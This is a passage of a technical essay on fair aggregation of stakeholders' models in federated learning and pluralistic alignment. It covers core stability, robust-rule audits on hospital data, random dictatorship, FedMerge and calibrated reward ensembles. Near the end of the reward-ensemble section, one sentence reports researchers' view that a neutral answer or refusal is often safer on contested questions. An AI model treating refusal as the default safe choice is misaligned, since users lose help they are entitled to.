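$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i(\theta')}{u_i(\theta^*)}\;\le\;n$$

If a group S had a valid complaint, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and one would exceed it. Those ratios alone would add up to more than n, which is impossible. Chaudhury and colleagues also prove that core-stable models exist under somewhat weaker conditions.

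Their training method, CoreFed, maximises the product by dividing each participant's gradient by that participant's current utility, which is another form of adaptive weighting. Multiplying one stakeholder's utility by a constant doesn't affect the result, but the choice of M does. In the running example, the product is largest at about 4.1 when M is just above 20, and at the median, 2, when M is 40. An organiser who sets M higher than necessary, perhaps as a safety margin, therefore moves the outcome away from the minority.

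Neural networks do not have concave utilities, so the paper offers only a local guarantee for them: no group would gain much more than the permitted factor from any model within a certain distance.

The experiments compared CoreFed with federated averaging on census data and two image datasets. In one test with three participants and a larger image network, federated averaging gave utilities of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46, while CoreFed gave 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32. The worst-served participant gained far more than the other two lost. With ten participants, CoreFed raised the lowest utility from 1.15 to 1.42. But the experiments tested the inequality above only against the federated averaging model, so they don't rule out a complaint from a group that prefers some other model.

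Core stability also doesn't predict who will leave. Three in ten participants who could double their utility by leaving together have a strong reason to go, but no valid complaint under the definition. Other work models the decision to leave more directly. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, set payments to minimise the largest dissatisfaction of any subgroup. *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (2026) considers several groups that each train their own model, and calls the arrangement stable if no participant gains by joining another group or working alone. Both papers include payments, so a participant may stay for the money despite disliking the model.

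### The proportional veto core

When stakeholders care only about outcomes very close to their favorite, it may be impossible to guarantee everyone even a small fraction of their best utility. Suppose models lie on a line from 0 to 1. One stakeholder's utility is 1 at 0 and falls to zero by 0.1, while the other's is 1 at 1 and falls to zero by 0.9. Every model gives at least one of them zero utility. *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* (Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of example to argue for using stakeholders' rankings of models instead of their utilities.

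A model's rank for a stakeholder is the fraction of all possible models that the stakeholder likes no better than that one. A group T of the n stakeholders blocks a model if at least 1 − |T|/n + ε of all models are at least as good for every member and better for at least one, where ε is a small allowance. The proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981, is the set of models that no group blocks. In effect, three stakeholders in ten who share the same preferences can veto the 30% of models they like least.

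This test does distinguish between the ordinary rules in the running example. With a range of 0 to 20, a single stakeholder can block an outcome if they prefer at least 80% of the range to it. The stakeholder at 16 prefers every higher outcome to the median of 2 (90% of the range) and to the trimmed mean of 3 (85%), so both fail. The mean of 5 passes, as does any other outcome between about 4 and 8.

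Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the core is never empty under mild conditions, which ordinary neural networks meet. Their proof is also a procedure in which the stakeholders take turns deleting models. Each deletes slightly less than 1/n of the original set, choosing the models they like least among those left. Some models always remain, and no group can block them. Which models remain depends on the order of turns. In the running example, going from the lowest peak to the highest leaves outcomes near 8, while the reverse order leaves them near 4.

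Ranks also depend on which models count as possible. If the range in the running example extends to 100, the stakeholder at 16 prefers only 28% of the range to the median, so the median passes again. The problem is much worse for large networks, because almost every setting of a billion parameters produces nonsense. Any working model then ranks near the top for everyone, so the guarantee means very little.

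The team's algorithm, Rank-Core-Fed, avoids this by ranking a limited set of sensible candidates. It first trains a model by federated averaging. Each participant then proposes several models by moving different distances from this model in the direction that most improves its own utility. The participants take turns deleting their least preferred candidates, and the server picks the remaining one with the highest total utility. The guarantee covers only these candidates, which all lie along lines starting from the averaged model.

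The researchers tested the algorithm on images rotated by different angles for different participants, and recorded the lowest rank that any participant gave the final model. With 100 participants and the most varied rotations, the lowest rank was 0.79 for federated averaging, 0.81 for CoreFed and 0.85 for Rank-Core-Fed. With the least varied rotations, it was 0.88, 0.89 and 0.95. Total utility was about the same throughout. The gains were modest but consistent. However, one network can learn every rotation, and neither study of the core tested participants who wanted opposite answers to the same question.

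### The objection that averaging is a category error

All these tests assume that it makes sense to combine people's values. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) reject this assumption in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, their critique of Delphi, a language model trained on crowd-sourced moral judgments. Under the heading "The Tyranny of the Mean", they recall Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. Averaging the guesses worked because the ox had a weight that anyone could check. They argue that a moral question has no such answer, so treating the average judgment as correct is a category error.

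They add that the average often reflects majority prejudice, such as hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. They call fixing today's average in a model "populism without democracy" because it leaves people no way to contest that average, and dissent has changed moral views before, as with slavery and homosexuality.

The usual reply is that some decision is unavoidable. A car with failed brakes will hit someone, and a shared medical chatbot must either answer a disputed question or refuse, which also favours one side. If nobody combines the stakeholders' views, the developer's view prevails by default. Talat and colleagues answer that engineers don't have to build machines that pass moral judgment, and can instead use models to assist human decisions. Their argument is a good reason not to build a general moral oracle like Delphi, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot that strangers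 consult about their health.

The objection is a strong argument against treating the mean as an estimate of moral truth. It has less force against treating the mean as a compromise among people who must share a model, since a compromise can be fair without being correct. A proportional rule still gives every minority its share, whether that minority is cruel or vulnerable. Renault and Trannoy say that a minority does not deserve protection merely because it exists.

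*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that developers cannot avoid moral commitments by holding a vote. Someone still has to decide who may take part, how to measure their views and which rule to use, and these choices are easy to hide inside a trained model. Having to make a decision therefore justifies using some rule, but not any particular one. An organiser who picks the mean should be able to say which minorities it protects and why, and should give those it doesn't protect a way to reopen the decision.

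## Auditing a rule on real participants

How a rule treats a particular group depends on how the members' models differ, so an organiser can't predict it from the rule's formal properties. The organiser has to run the rule on those models and measure who gains and who loses. Adnan Malkani did this for groups of hospitals in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (November 2026), and organisers elsewhere can use the same steps to audit a rule.

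The hospitals differ in their patients and data, but not in their declared values. They all want correct predictions, and one hospital's records usually improve another's predictions. In a dispute about values, a rival's values seldom improve a stakeholder's model by that stakeholder's own standards, so the accuracy figures don't apply. The checks on numbers, weights and influence still apply because they depend only on the submitted vectors and the rule.

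### The hospital study

The study used three datasets from FLamby, a public collection of medical data divided by the institution or region that supplied it:

| Dataset | Participants | Largest share of the records | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% (30 patients) |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% (40 patients) |
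| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% (9,930 images) | Centre 5, 1.9% (351 images) |

The heart disease score is accuracy. The breast cancer score is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by survival time, so random ranking would score about 50. The skin lesion score averages accuracy over the lesion types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

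Malkani compared eight rules: the mean, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, centred clipping and Bulyan, which uses Krum to choose several candidates and then averages them after trimming the extremes. Each rule had a version with equal weights and one with weights proportional to the number of records, though Krum ignores weights. Each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker. In other runs every hospital was honest but the server still guarded against one or two attackers, which shows how much harm the protection does when nobody attacks. The audit took 54,214 training runs, with 20 random seeds for most settings.

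Malkani wrote down in advance how to choose the learning rates, stopping points and clipping radii, and dated the two amendments that were needed. This precaution matters even more when values conflict, because an organiser who adjusts a clipping radius after seeing the results can choose the winner.

The averages are precise because there were many runs, but they describe only three groups of four or six members. The models were also simple. For the skin images, the centres trained only a final linear layer on features from a fixed pre-trained network. The breast cancer test sets contain just 32 deaths, so the scores for individual regions are noisy.

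### Checking the numbers and the weights

The first check is whether the group is large enough for the rule. Krum requires at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, and Bulyan requires 4f + 3. Krum and Multi-Krum therefore cannot tolerate even one attacker with four hospitals, and Bulyan cannot with four or six. No robust rule in the study can protect four hospitals against two attackers. More than a third of the combinations that Malkani listed failed a check of this kind, so they were never run.

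Other rules work with four hospitals, but some become identical. With one presumed attacker, the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which is also how the study's software computed the median. The two rules gave the same result in all 500 runs that Malkani compared, so an organiser who tests both is testing the same rule twice. That rule is also the version of the median that a stakeholder can manipulate. Bucketing doesn't help groups this small either, since pairing four hospitals leaves only two averages.

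The next check is whether any participant is a dictator, able to decide the outcome alone. On the skin dataset with one presumed attacker, every rule except Bulyan has enough participants. But centre 0 holds 53.4% of the images, and a participant with more than half the weight determines a weighted median. The weighted coordinate-wise and geometric medians both returned centre 0's update, leaving the other five centres with almost no influence. Weighted clipping avoided this problem when every centre was honest, but when centre 0 attacked, that centre outweighed the other five combined.

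A group can also acquire a dictator when a member leaves. No heart hospital holds half the patients, but Hungary would hold 59.9% of the remaining patients if Cleveland left, and Cleveland would hold 63.4% if Hungary left. Stopping an algorithm early can also give a minority control. The two largest breast cancer regions together hold just under 48% of the patients, too few to control a fully computed geometric median, but they could control the version that stopped after ten steps of Weiszfeld's algorithm.

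### Measuring relative influence

Relative influence is a participant's actual share of the combined update divided by its nominal share. For a median, the actual share is the fraction of parameters for which that participant's value is the median. A relative influence of 1 means the two shares are equal. Under the weighted medians, centre 0 had a relative influence of 1/0.534 = 1.87, and the others had between 0.00 and 0.01.

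Without data weights, no hospital was a dictator, but the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping all tended to reduce the influence of hospitals whose updates lay further from the consensus. In the heart disease dataset, Switzerland, the smallest hospital, had a relative influence of 0.49 under the median and 0.66 under the geometric median. In the skin dataset, the hospital that lost influence was the largest, centre 0, with 0.48 and 0.43 respectively. Centre 0 therefore supplied about 8% of the result under the median, although it held more than half the images. The smallest centre got 1.56 to 1.67 times its share, and the geometric median raised its accuracy from 76.6% to 91.3% while lowering the overall score from 49.6 to 44.2.

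Krum was the most erratic rule. On the breast cancer data, it gave Canada, with 40 patients, 4.4 times its nominal share, meaning that it selected Canada's update in about 73% of rounds. The overall score fell from 82.0 to 69.0. Of the robust rules, clipping reduced participants' influence the least, since its least influential participant kept 0.64, 0.87 and 0.83 of its share on the three datasets.

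With only four or six points per dataset, the correlation between distance and influence is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the theory that these rules discount outliers. An outlying hospital may have unusual patients or may just have trained with longer steps, but an outlier among stakeholders with conflicting values is likely to be a dissenter.

When a rule rejects whole updates, an organiser can count whose updates it rejects. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for q-fair training, which gives more weight to participants with a high loss. They looked at the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss, under seven attacks and on four datasets. A filter that rejects the longest updates removed 22% to 36% of them, because q-fair weighting lengthens those updates. Their own method, which compares each update with examples the server trusts, removed at most 10%.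 The 10% figure comes entirely from one attack on a news-classification task, in which the method rejected 68% of the high-loss honest updates and none of the attackers'. The method also needs 20 trusted labelled examples of each class, and where values conflict, whoever labels them decides which stakeholders' updates look like attacks.

Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the server assumes too many attackers. In a single test on handwritten digits, the server kept guarding against four attackers while the true number fell from four to zero. Accuracy barely changed, so an organiser who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the lowest share of the honest participants' fairness-weighted influence that survived screening fell from 84% to 61%.

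An audit of influence should also include participants whose updates never enter the average. As *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) points out, servers commonly ignore updates that arrive after a deadline, so participants with slow equipment may have no influence.

### Reporting the worst-served participant

Low influence does not always mean a bad result when participants share a goal. On heart disease, the unweighted median halved Switzerland's influence, yet both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst-served hospital were higher than under the mean. An audit therefore has to measure outcomes as well. Malkani reports these accuracies for the heart hospitals, in per cent, with the average first and the worst-served hospital second:

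| Rule | Equal weights | Weighted by records |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 / 66.6 | 74.3 / 63.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 73.8 / 58.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 74.3 / 65.4 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 74.5 / 63.4 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 74.7 / 61.6 |

Weighting by records raised the average score and lowered the worst score under every rule. Part of the rise in the average comes from Malkani's measure, which counts each hospital by its number of test patients and so favours the same large hospitals as the weights do. But on the skin dataset, weighting raised both the mean's overall score, from 49.6 to 54.8, and the worst centre's, from 43.8 to 48.8. The dictatorship there did harm even without an attack, since Centre 1's accuracy was 74.3% under the weighted mean and 43.1% under the weighted median.

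An attack can also be mild on average but severe for one participant. In one attack, the attacker set each parameter one standard deviation below the honest mean, well inside the range of honest values. On the heart disease data, this was the mildest attack on average. It changed the worst-served honest hospital's accuracy by 0.3 points under the unweighted mean, but lowered it by 9.5 points under the median. Medians protect well against absurd values, but a plausible value slightly to one side can still change which report is in the middle.

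Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, show that a model's overall accuracy can stay high while its accuracy on some of the data falls sharply. In a constructed example, six participants train a model to output 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and only one participant has examples of the input (0, 1). Both Krum and the trimmed mean treated that participant as an attacker. Accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while overall accuracy was still 92%. They also simulated an attacker who tried to make a census model less accurate for women. Under plain averaging, overall accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 81.6%, but the gap in accuracy between women and everyone else grew by 53 points.

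Krum and the trimmed mean blocked most of that attack. They also widened the gap between common and uncommon census records, but by only 0.5 and 2 points, so the unfairness they add on real data can be far smaller than in an example built to show it. Rance and Svoboda also tried measuring outcomes directly and rejecting any model that made the combined one less fair. This defence stopped the attack on an image task. In another constructed example, however, it rejected an honest participant whose data would have improved the model later in training, because it judged each contribution by its immediate effect.

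Other studies disagree about how widespread the harm is. *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested six robust methods on three image datasets and found that all of them treated groups less fairly than weighted averaging did, even without attacks. Touat and Bouchenak (2023), whose work Malkani cites, observed demographic unfairness under robust rules on tabular data. Malkani found that the unweighted median lowered the worst-served participant's score from 43.8 to 37.1 on the skin dataset, but raised it on the heart disease dataset and made little difference on the breast cancer one. Because the effect can go either way, an organiser has to measure it.

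### Separating an attack from an absence

When a large hospital attacks, the others lose its honest data as well as suffering its false updates. To separate the two, Malkani ran a leave-one-out control for each case, training the same model without the attacking hospital. The remaining hospitals processed their records in exactly the same order in each version, so chance differences largely cancel. If M is the score on the honest hospitals, then

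$$\underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{total change}}=\underbrace{M_{\text{absent}}-M_{\text{clean}}}_{\text{lost data}}+\underbrace{M_{\text{attacked}}-M_{\text{absent}}}_{\text{attack damage}}$$

When centre 0 attacked on the skin dataset, the losses in points were:

| Rule | Lost data | Attack damage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Mean, weighted | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median | 7.5 | 3.8 |
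| Median, weighted | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| Trimmed mean, weighted | 12.1 | 3.0 |
| Centred clipping | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Centred clipping, weighted | 15.6 | 16.1 |

Without the control, an organiser would see the score under the unweighted median fall by 11.3 points and might reject the rule, although the attack caused only a third of the loss. On the heart disease dataset, when Cleveland attacked, the median lost 19.1 points from the missing data and none from the attack. By contrast, the attack caused most of the weighted median's loss on the skin dataset.

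The weighted trimmed mean avoided that damage because it drops values based on a count of participants and applies the weights only to the values that remain. For small groups, Malkani recommends trimming before weighting in this way, or unweighted clipping. The advice applies even when one participant holds well under half the weight. Northeast held 28.6% of the breast cancer patients, and weighting the geometric median by records raised the damage Northeast's attacks caused from 6.9 to 14.5 points.

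The separation fails for some attacks. One standard attack builds its false update from the average of all the honest updates, including the attacker's own, which restores part of the missing data. Malkani excluded it from these figures because it distorted the attack damage by up to 24.9 points.

### Asking what each participant would lose by leaving

The same controls show what a hospital loses by staying out. Malkani tested each model on patients from the hospital left out of its training. The largest losses were 34.4 points on heart disease (Hungary), 14.9 on breast cancer (Europe) and 42.0 on the skin dataset. But under the weighted medians on the skin dataset, centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points each, because they had no influence on the model even when they took part. A participant who cannot see the weights can therefore detect a dictatorship from a loss close to zero.

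These figures describe a hospital that leaves and then uses the others' model, but it might do better by training its own. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023) compares joining with training alone. It uses US census data, divided among 51 parties (one for each state and one for Puerto Rico), to train models that predict income. Joining raised average accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5%, but it also widened the gap between the sexes on a standard measure of unequal error rates from 0.146 to 0.198. The corresponding gap by race rose only from 0.506 to 0.514, which is within the variation between runs. A state that compared only its accuracy would join, and might not notice that some of its residents were now treated worse relative to others.

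### The audit for conflicting values

For a merge of models with conflicting values, the steps become the following checks:

1. Count the stakeholders and exclude rules that cannot work with so few. Five companies can use Krum against one attacker but not two, and cannot use Bulyan at all. If the number is even, publish how the median chooses between the two middle reports.

2. Add up the weights, then repeat the sum for every possible departure. Counting people in the medical example gives nobody a majority, but if any one of the three participants leaves, one of the other two gains it. Compare the merged model with each submitted model as well, since an exact match exposes a dictator whatever the nominal weights.

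3. Measure relative influence on answers instead of raw parameters. On the prompts where the stakeholders' models disagree, divide the share of disputes that each stakeholder wins by their share of the weight. For example, the 30% minority at right angles to the majority, which wins 25.8% of disputes under the mean, has a relative influence of 0.86. With more than two sides, allies win disputes together, so the figures are most useful for comparing stakeholders.

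4. Let each stakeholder judge the merged model by their own standards, and publish the lowest result beside the average. Counting the answers that each stakeholder finds unacceptable avoids comparing scores on different scales.

5. Merge three times for each stakeholder: without their model, with it, and with its difference from the base model doubled. If the base value is 0 in the running example, the stakeholder at 16 produces outcomes of 2.25, 5 and 8.2 under the mean, 1.5, 3 and 3 under the trimmed mean, and 1.5, 2 and 2 under the median. The first step up is the effect of an honest vote, and the second is the reward for exaggerating. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FairRFL*, call participants who skew a shared model towards their own optimum "selfish", and this test shows how much a rule would give them. A second test should change the direction of the submitted vector, because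 doubling its length misses the ways to manipulate a geometric median.

6. Ask whether a stakeholder who leaves can also refuse the merged model. Under the mean in the running example, the stakeholder at 16 is 11 from the outcome after joining and 13.75 from it after leaving, so someone who must live with the result should stay. A company that can deploy its own model instead is at distance 0, and will join only if sharing brings it something else, such as lower costs or access to the others' users.

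## Alternatives to a single averaged model

An audit sometimes shows that no merged model is acceptable. The stakeholders' peaks may fall into separate clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them. The merged model's answers may also be unlike any stakeholder's, as can happen when an engineer averages two networks whose hidden units are in different orders.

A compromise can still work when stakeholders fall into clusters. Suppose half the stakeholders want a chatbot to state drug doses on request and the other half want it to send users to a pharmacist. Each side values its own model at 1 and the other side's at 0. If everyone values the merged model at 0.8, the organiser should merge. If the merged model gives vague doses and everyone values it at 0.2, both sides would do better by tossing a coin to choose between their two models, which gives each side an expected value of 0.5.

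### Drawing one model at random

The coin toss extends to any number of stakeholders. The organiser picks one at random and deploys that stakeholder's model unchanged, a rule called random dictatorship. *Voting Systems, Honest Preferences and Pareto Optimality* (Zeckhauser, 1973) describes it with paper ballots. Each voter writes down one candidate, and the candidate named on a randomly drawn ballot wins. A candidate's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots, so the rule is proportional in expectation.

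Voters have no reason to lie. With m voters, someone who votes for B instead of their favourite, A, moves a probability of 1/m from A to B and leaves every other candidate's chances alone. Their expected utility changes by

$$\frac{v_B-v_A}{m}$$

where v_A and v_B are the utilities they attach to the two candidates. This is negative because A is their favourite. The argument needs neither single-peaked preferences nor any link between parameters and behaviour, so the draw works even for networks that no engineer could average. False identities still pay, however. By registering three times, the stakeholder at 16 in the running example raises their chance from 1/5 to 3/7.

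Suppose voters may hold any preferences over three or more outcomes. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that if a strategyproof rule based on rankings never picks an outcome that everyone ranks below some other, it must be a lottery over dictators. But he considered all the strategyproof lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide.

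One defect of the draw is that it misses good compromises. In Zeckhauser's example, one voter values A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. The draw picks A or C and gives each voter an expected utility of 0.5, although both would get 0.9 from B. If both valued B at only 0.1, no alternative to the draw could benefit both. The organiser could offer a compromise first and hold the draw only if someone refuses. But a stakeholder who likes the compromise could then pressure the others to accept it by submitting a model they would find intolerable if it were drawn.

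The draw is also risky. Its expected outcome in the running example is 5, the same as the mean, but the outcome itself is 0, 1, 2, 6 or 16. The expected total squared loss is 344, compared with 172 at the mean. When each peak is equally likely to be drawn, the expected loss is always exactly double the loss at the mean, for any peaks and any number of parameters, because the variance of the outcome adds as much loss as the spread of the peaks causes.

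How much this matters depends on how much a single draw decides. Zeckhauser accepts that one narrow decision may cater heavily to one person, but he wants "momentous social decisions" to take more than one person's preferences into account. He objects most strongly when a single choice settles every issue at once and gives one voter the best outcome and another the worst. Deploying a chatbot comes close to that, since one draw fixes its answers on every subject.

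Repeating the draw prevents a single result from deciding every case. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) describes a hypothetical legislature elected by a separate draw in each district. A chatbot could similarly draw a model for each conversation. In 100 draws, a 30% minority would win 30 on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. *Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) notes that a proportional lottery gives minorities a chance but lowers average satisfaction. When 70% of stakeholders want one thing and 30% another, stakeholders get what they want with an average probability of 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.7 under majority rule. Separate draws may also give two patients opposite advice on the same question.

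Participants who hoped to learn from one another's data lose that benefit too, because each deployed model has learned from only one of them.

### Giving each participant their own mixture

If stakeholders don't have to share a model, the organiser can store several and combine them differently for each person. Users can set the mixture themselves, as the designers of Rewarded Soups intended, or the server can learn it. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FedMerge*, chose the second approach. Their server stores d shared models, Θ₁ to Θ_d, and sends client i one model merged with that client's own weights:

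$$\theta_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{ij}\,\Theta_j$$

The client trains this model on private data and returns the change, Δθ_i. The server then updates both the shared models and the weights:

$$\Delta\Theta_j=\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,w_{ij}\,\Delta\theta_i,\qquad \Delta w_{ij}=\frac{n_i}{n}\;\Theta_j\cdot\Delta\theta_i$$

Here n_i/n is the client's share of the data. A shared model learns most from the clients that rely on it. A client's weight on a shared model grows when the client's change points in that model's direction. A further step keeps the weights positive and makes each client's weights sum to one. The shared models start from random values. This would normally ruin an average, but here training improves the mixtures themselves.

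Chen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, divided among 50 clients. In one version the clients formed five clusters, each with its own categories of image. In the other, every client had a different mix. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Five clusters | Every client different |
|---|---|---|
| One model by federated averaging | 30.3 | 29.2 |
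| 15 shared models, 10 picked at random for each client, equal weights | 34.1 | 45.5 |
| 15 shared models, learned weights | 53.3 | 51.2 |

Learning the weights helped most when the clients formed clusters. Clients in the same cluster ended up with similar weights, even though the server had not been told which clients belonged together. An organiser could use the weights to see which clients agree with each other. In another test, eight clients each had a different language task. FedMerge scored 74.9 on average for word overlap with the correct answers, against 73.8 for a method in which clients download several adapters and combine them locally. The lead was small, but each FedMerge client had to handle only one adapter.

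These clients needed different skills, but the same mechanism could serve different values. In the running example, two shared models at 0 and 16 could give all five stakeholders their peaks. The stakeholder at 6 would put a weight of 0.625 on the model at 0 and 0.375 on the model at 16. With many parameters, five stakeholders with unrelated peaks might need five models, which leaves little to share. Data shares still matter. In the medical example, the insurer holds 75% of the records, so it would have the most influence on the shared models in the patients' association's mixture.

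Personalisation removes a conflict only where one person's model does not affect anyone else. It works well for the tone or length of answers. But a passenger who chooses a car's ethical settings also chooses for pedestrians, and an insurer may use its own model to decide customers' claims. In such cases the stakeholders still need a voting rule to decide jointly how much each may personalise their model.

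### Calibrating several reward functions to the spread of judgments

A developer who trains on human comparisons may not know who the stakeholders are. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with an ensemble of k reward functions r_j, whose weights α_j sum to one. Each function ranks the responses to a prompt. For two responses y and y′, the ensemble's support for y is the total weight of the functions that prefer it:

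$$\hat p(y,y')=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(y)>r_j(y')\big]$$

An ensemble of reward functions is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions that prefer response y (p̂) matches the share of annotators who prefer it (p). The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p)² over pairs. If 70% of annotators prefer y, a single reward function that sides with them has an error of 0.3² = 0.09 on that pair, while two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can bring it to zero.

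No efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt (assuming P ≠ NP), but a small ensemble can come close. If k annotators are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 functions must have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however many annotators there are.

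Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one function at a time. The first learns to predict the annotators' vote shares, and each later one learns from the remaining errors. After each addition, they recalculate all the weights. They trained up to eight reward functions on each of four datasets, three with human annotators and one with model-generated scores. On every dataset, two to four functions had a lower error on new prompts than any single function could, and the gains tapered off at about six. That comparison covers only single functions that favour one side of each pair outright. A single model that predicted vote shares might also have a low error, but training a chatbot to maximise its score would still push the chatbot towards one kind of answer.

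A low average error does not guarantee that a minority keeps its share. Suppose 90% of annotators have one ranking and 10% have the reverse. An ensemble that leaves out the 10% has an error of only 0.1² = 0.01. The paper's theorem on removing outliers permits leaving out functions that disagree with a random annotator several times as often as the best possible function does. Here the majority's function disagrees with a random annotator 10% of the time and the minority's 90%, so the minority's function counts as an outlier. An organiser who wants to protect a group of a given size should therefore require an error well below the square of that group's share and check disputed pairs separately.

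Matching annotators' pairwise preferences also doesn't determine how often each response is ranked first. If half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them a, c, b and half b, c, a. But c is the favourite of half the annotators in the first population and of none in the second. An ensemble could therefore be perfectly calibrated to the first population's pairwise preferences and still never rank c first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data cannot settle this, and that developers would have to ask annotators for fuller rankings.

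With an ensemble, the developer must still decide which answer a user sees. The developer fine-tunes one language model for each reward function and can then show users all the answers, merge the answers into one statement, let users choose a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights. The last option is a random dictatorship of the reward functions. All four options require training and storing several models and collecting several votes on each comparison. For highly contested questions, the team suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

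### Grading candidate models

Stakeholders can also vote on how models behave. In *FedMaJ*, clients grade seven candidate models from Very Poor to Excellent. Each candidate comes from a different rule, which weights the clients' updates equally or by data, loss, remaining resources, connection quality, wireless distortion or past participation. Under Majority Judgment, the server adopts the rule whose model has the highest median grade. If rules tie, the server removes one copy of the median grade from each and compares the new medians.

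Software calculates the clients' grades from the designers' formula, so the clients don't choose them freely. Part of the score depends on whether a client's weight matches its loss, so a client with a low loss and a high weight gives the candidate a lower grade, even though the model works well for that client. To settle a dispute about values, the organiser would have to let stakeholders judge the answers themselves.

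The main test simulated 40 clients and a model with 60 parameters. Influence was measured by an index that equals 1 when every client has had the same total influence:

| Method | Accuracy | Evenness of influence |
|---|---|---|
| FedMaJ | 0.910 | 0.954 |
| Same system, choosing by average score | 0.913 | 0.952 |
| Equal weights throughout | 0.911 | 0.962 |
| Weights by data throughout | 0.929 | 0.887 |

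Weighting clients equally did as well as FedMaJ on both measures and required no voting. The accuracy measure also favours weighting clients by how much data they have, because it defines the right answer as the average of the clients' targets weighted that way.

The median made the choice of rule more stable than the average did. In a test that gave a losing candidate the top score on behalf of 10% of clients, the winner changed in 17% of votes under average scores and 8% under Majority Judgment. With 30% of clients, the figures were 40% and 22%.

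Grading is still open to strategy. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that this is true of every significant voting system in which chance plays no role. Suppose five stakeholders grade two models:

| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very Good | Very Good | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| B | Fair | Fair | Very Good | Fair | Excellent | Fair |

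A wins, although the third stakeholder prefers B. If that stakeholder grades A as Very Poor instead of Good, A's median falls to Poor and B wins. The median limits how far one person can move a grade, but a small move can change the winner. FedMaJ assumes that clients follow the grading formula and leaves strategic grading to future work. Its server cannot check a grade that depends on private data.

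A median grade doesn't protect minorities either. If seven stakeholders in ten grade a model Excellent and three grade it Very Poor, its median is Excellent, so it beats a model that all ten grade Very Good. Scoring the grades from 1 to 6 and averaging them would reverse the result, with 4.5 for the first model and 5 for the second. Tournesol's 20% quantile would also reverse it, because the first model's grade would be Very Poor. But under that rule, three stakeholders in ten could give any model a final grade of Very Poor, whether or not their grades were sincere.

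Voting on behaviour requires more communication than averaging parameters. FedMaJ held about 23 votes in 120 rounds, and for each vote the server sent out seven models instead of one. The choice of candidates also limits the possible outcomes. All seven of FedMaJ's candidates are weighted means of the same updates, so if every weighted mean is a compromise nobody accepts, the vote cannot produce anything better. An organiser can avoid this by letting each stakeholder nominate a candidate, which could be their own unmerged model.
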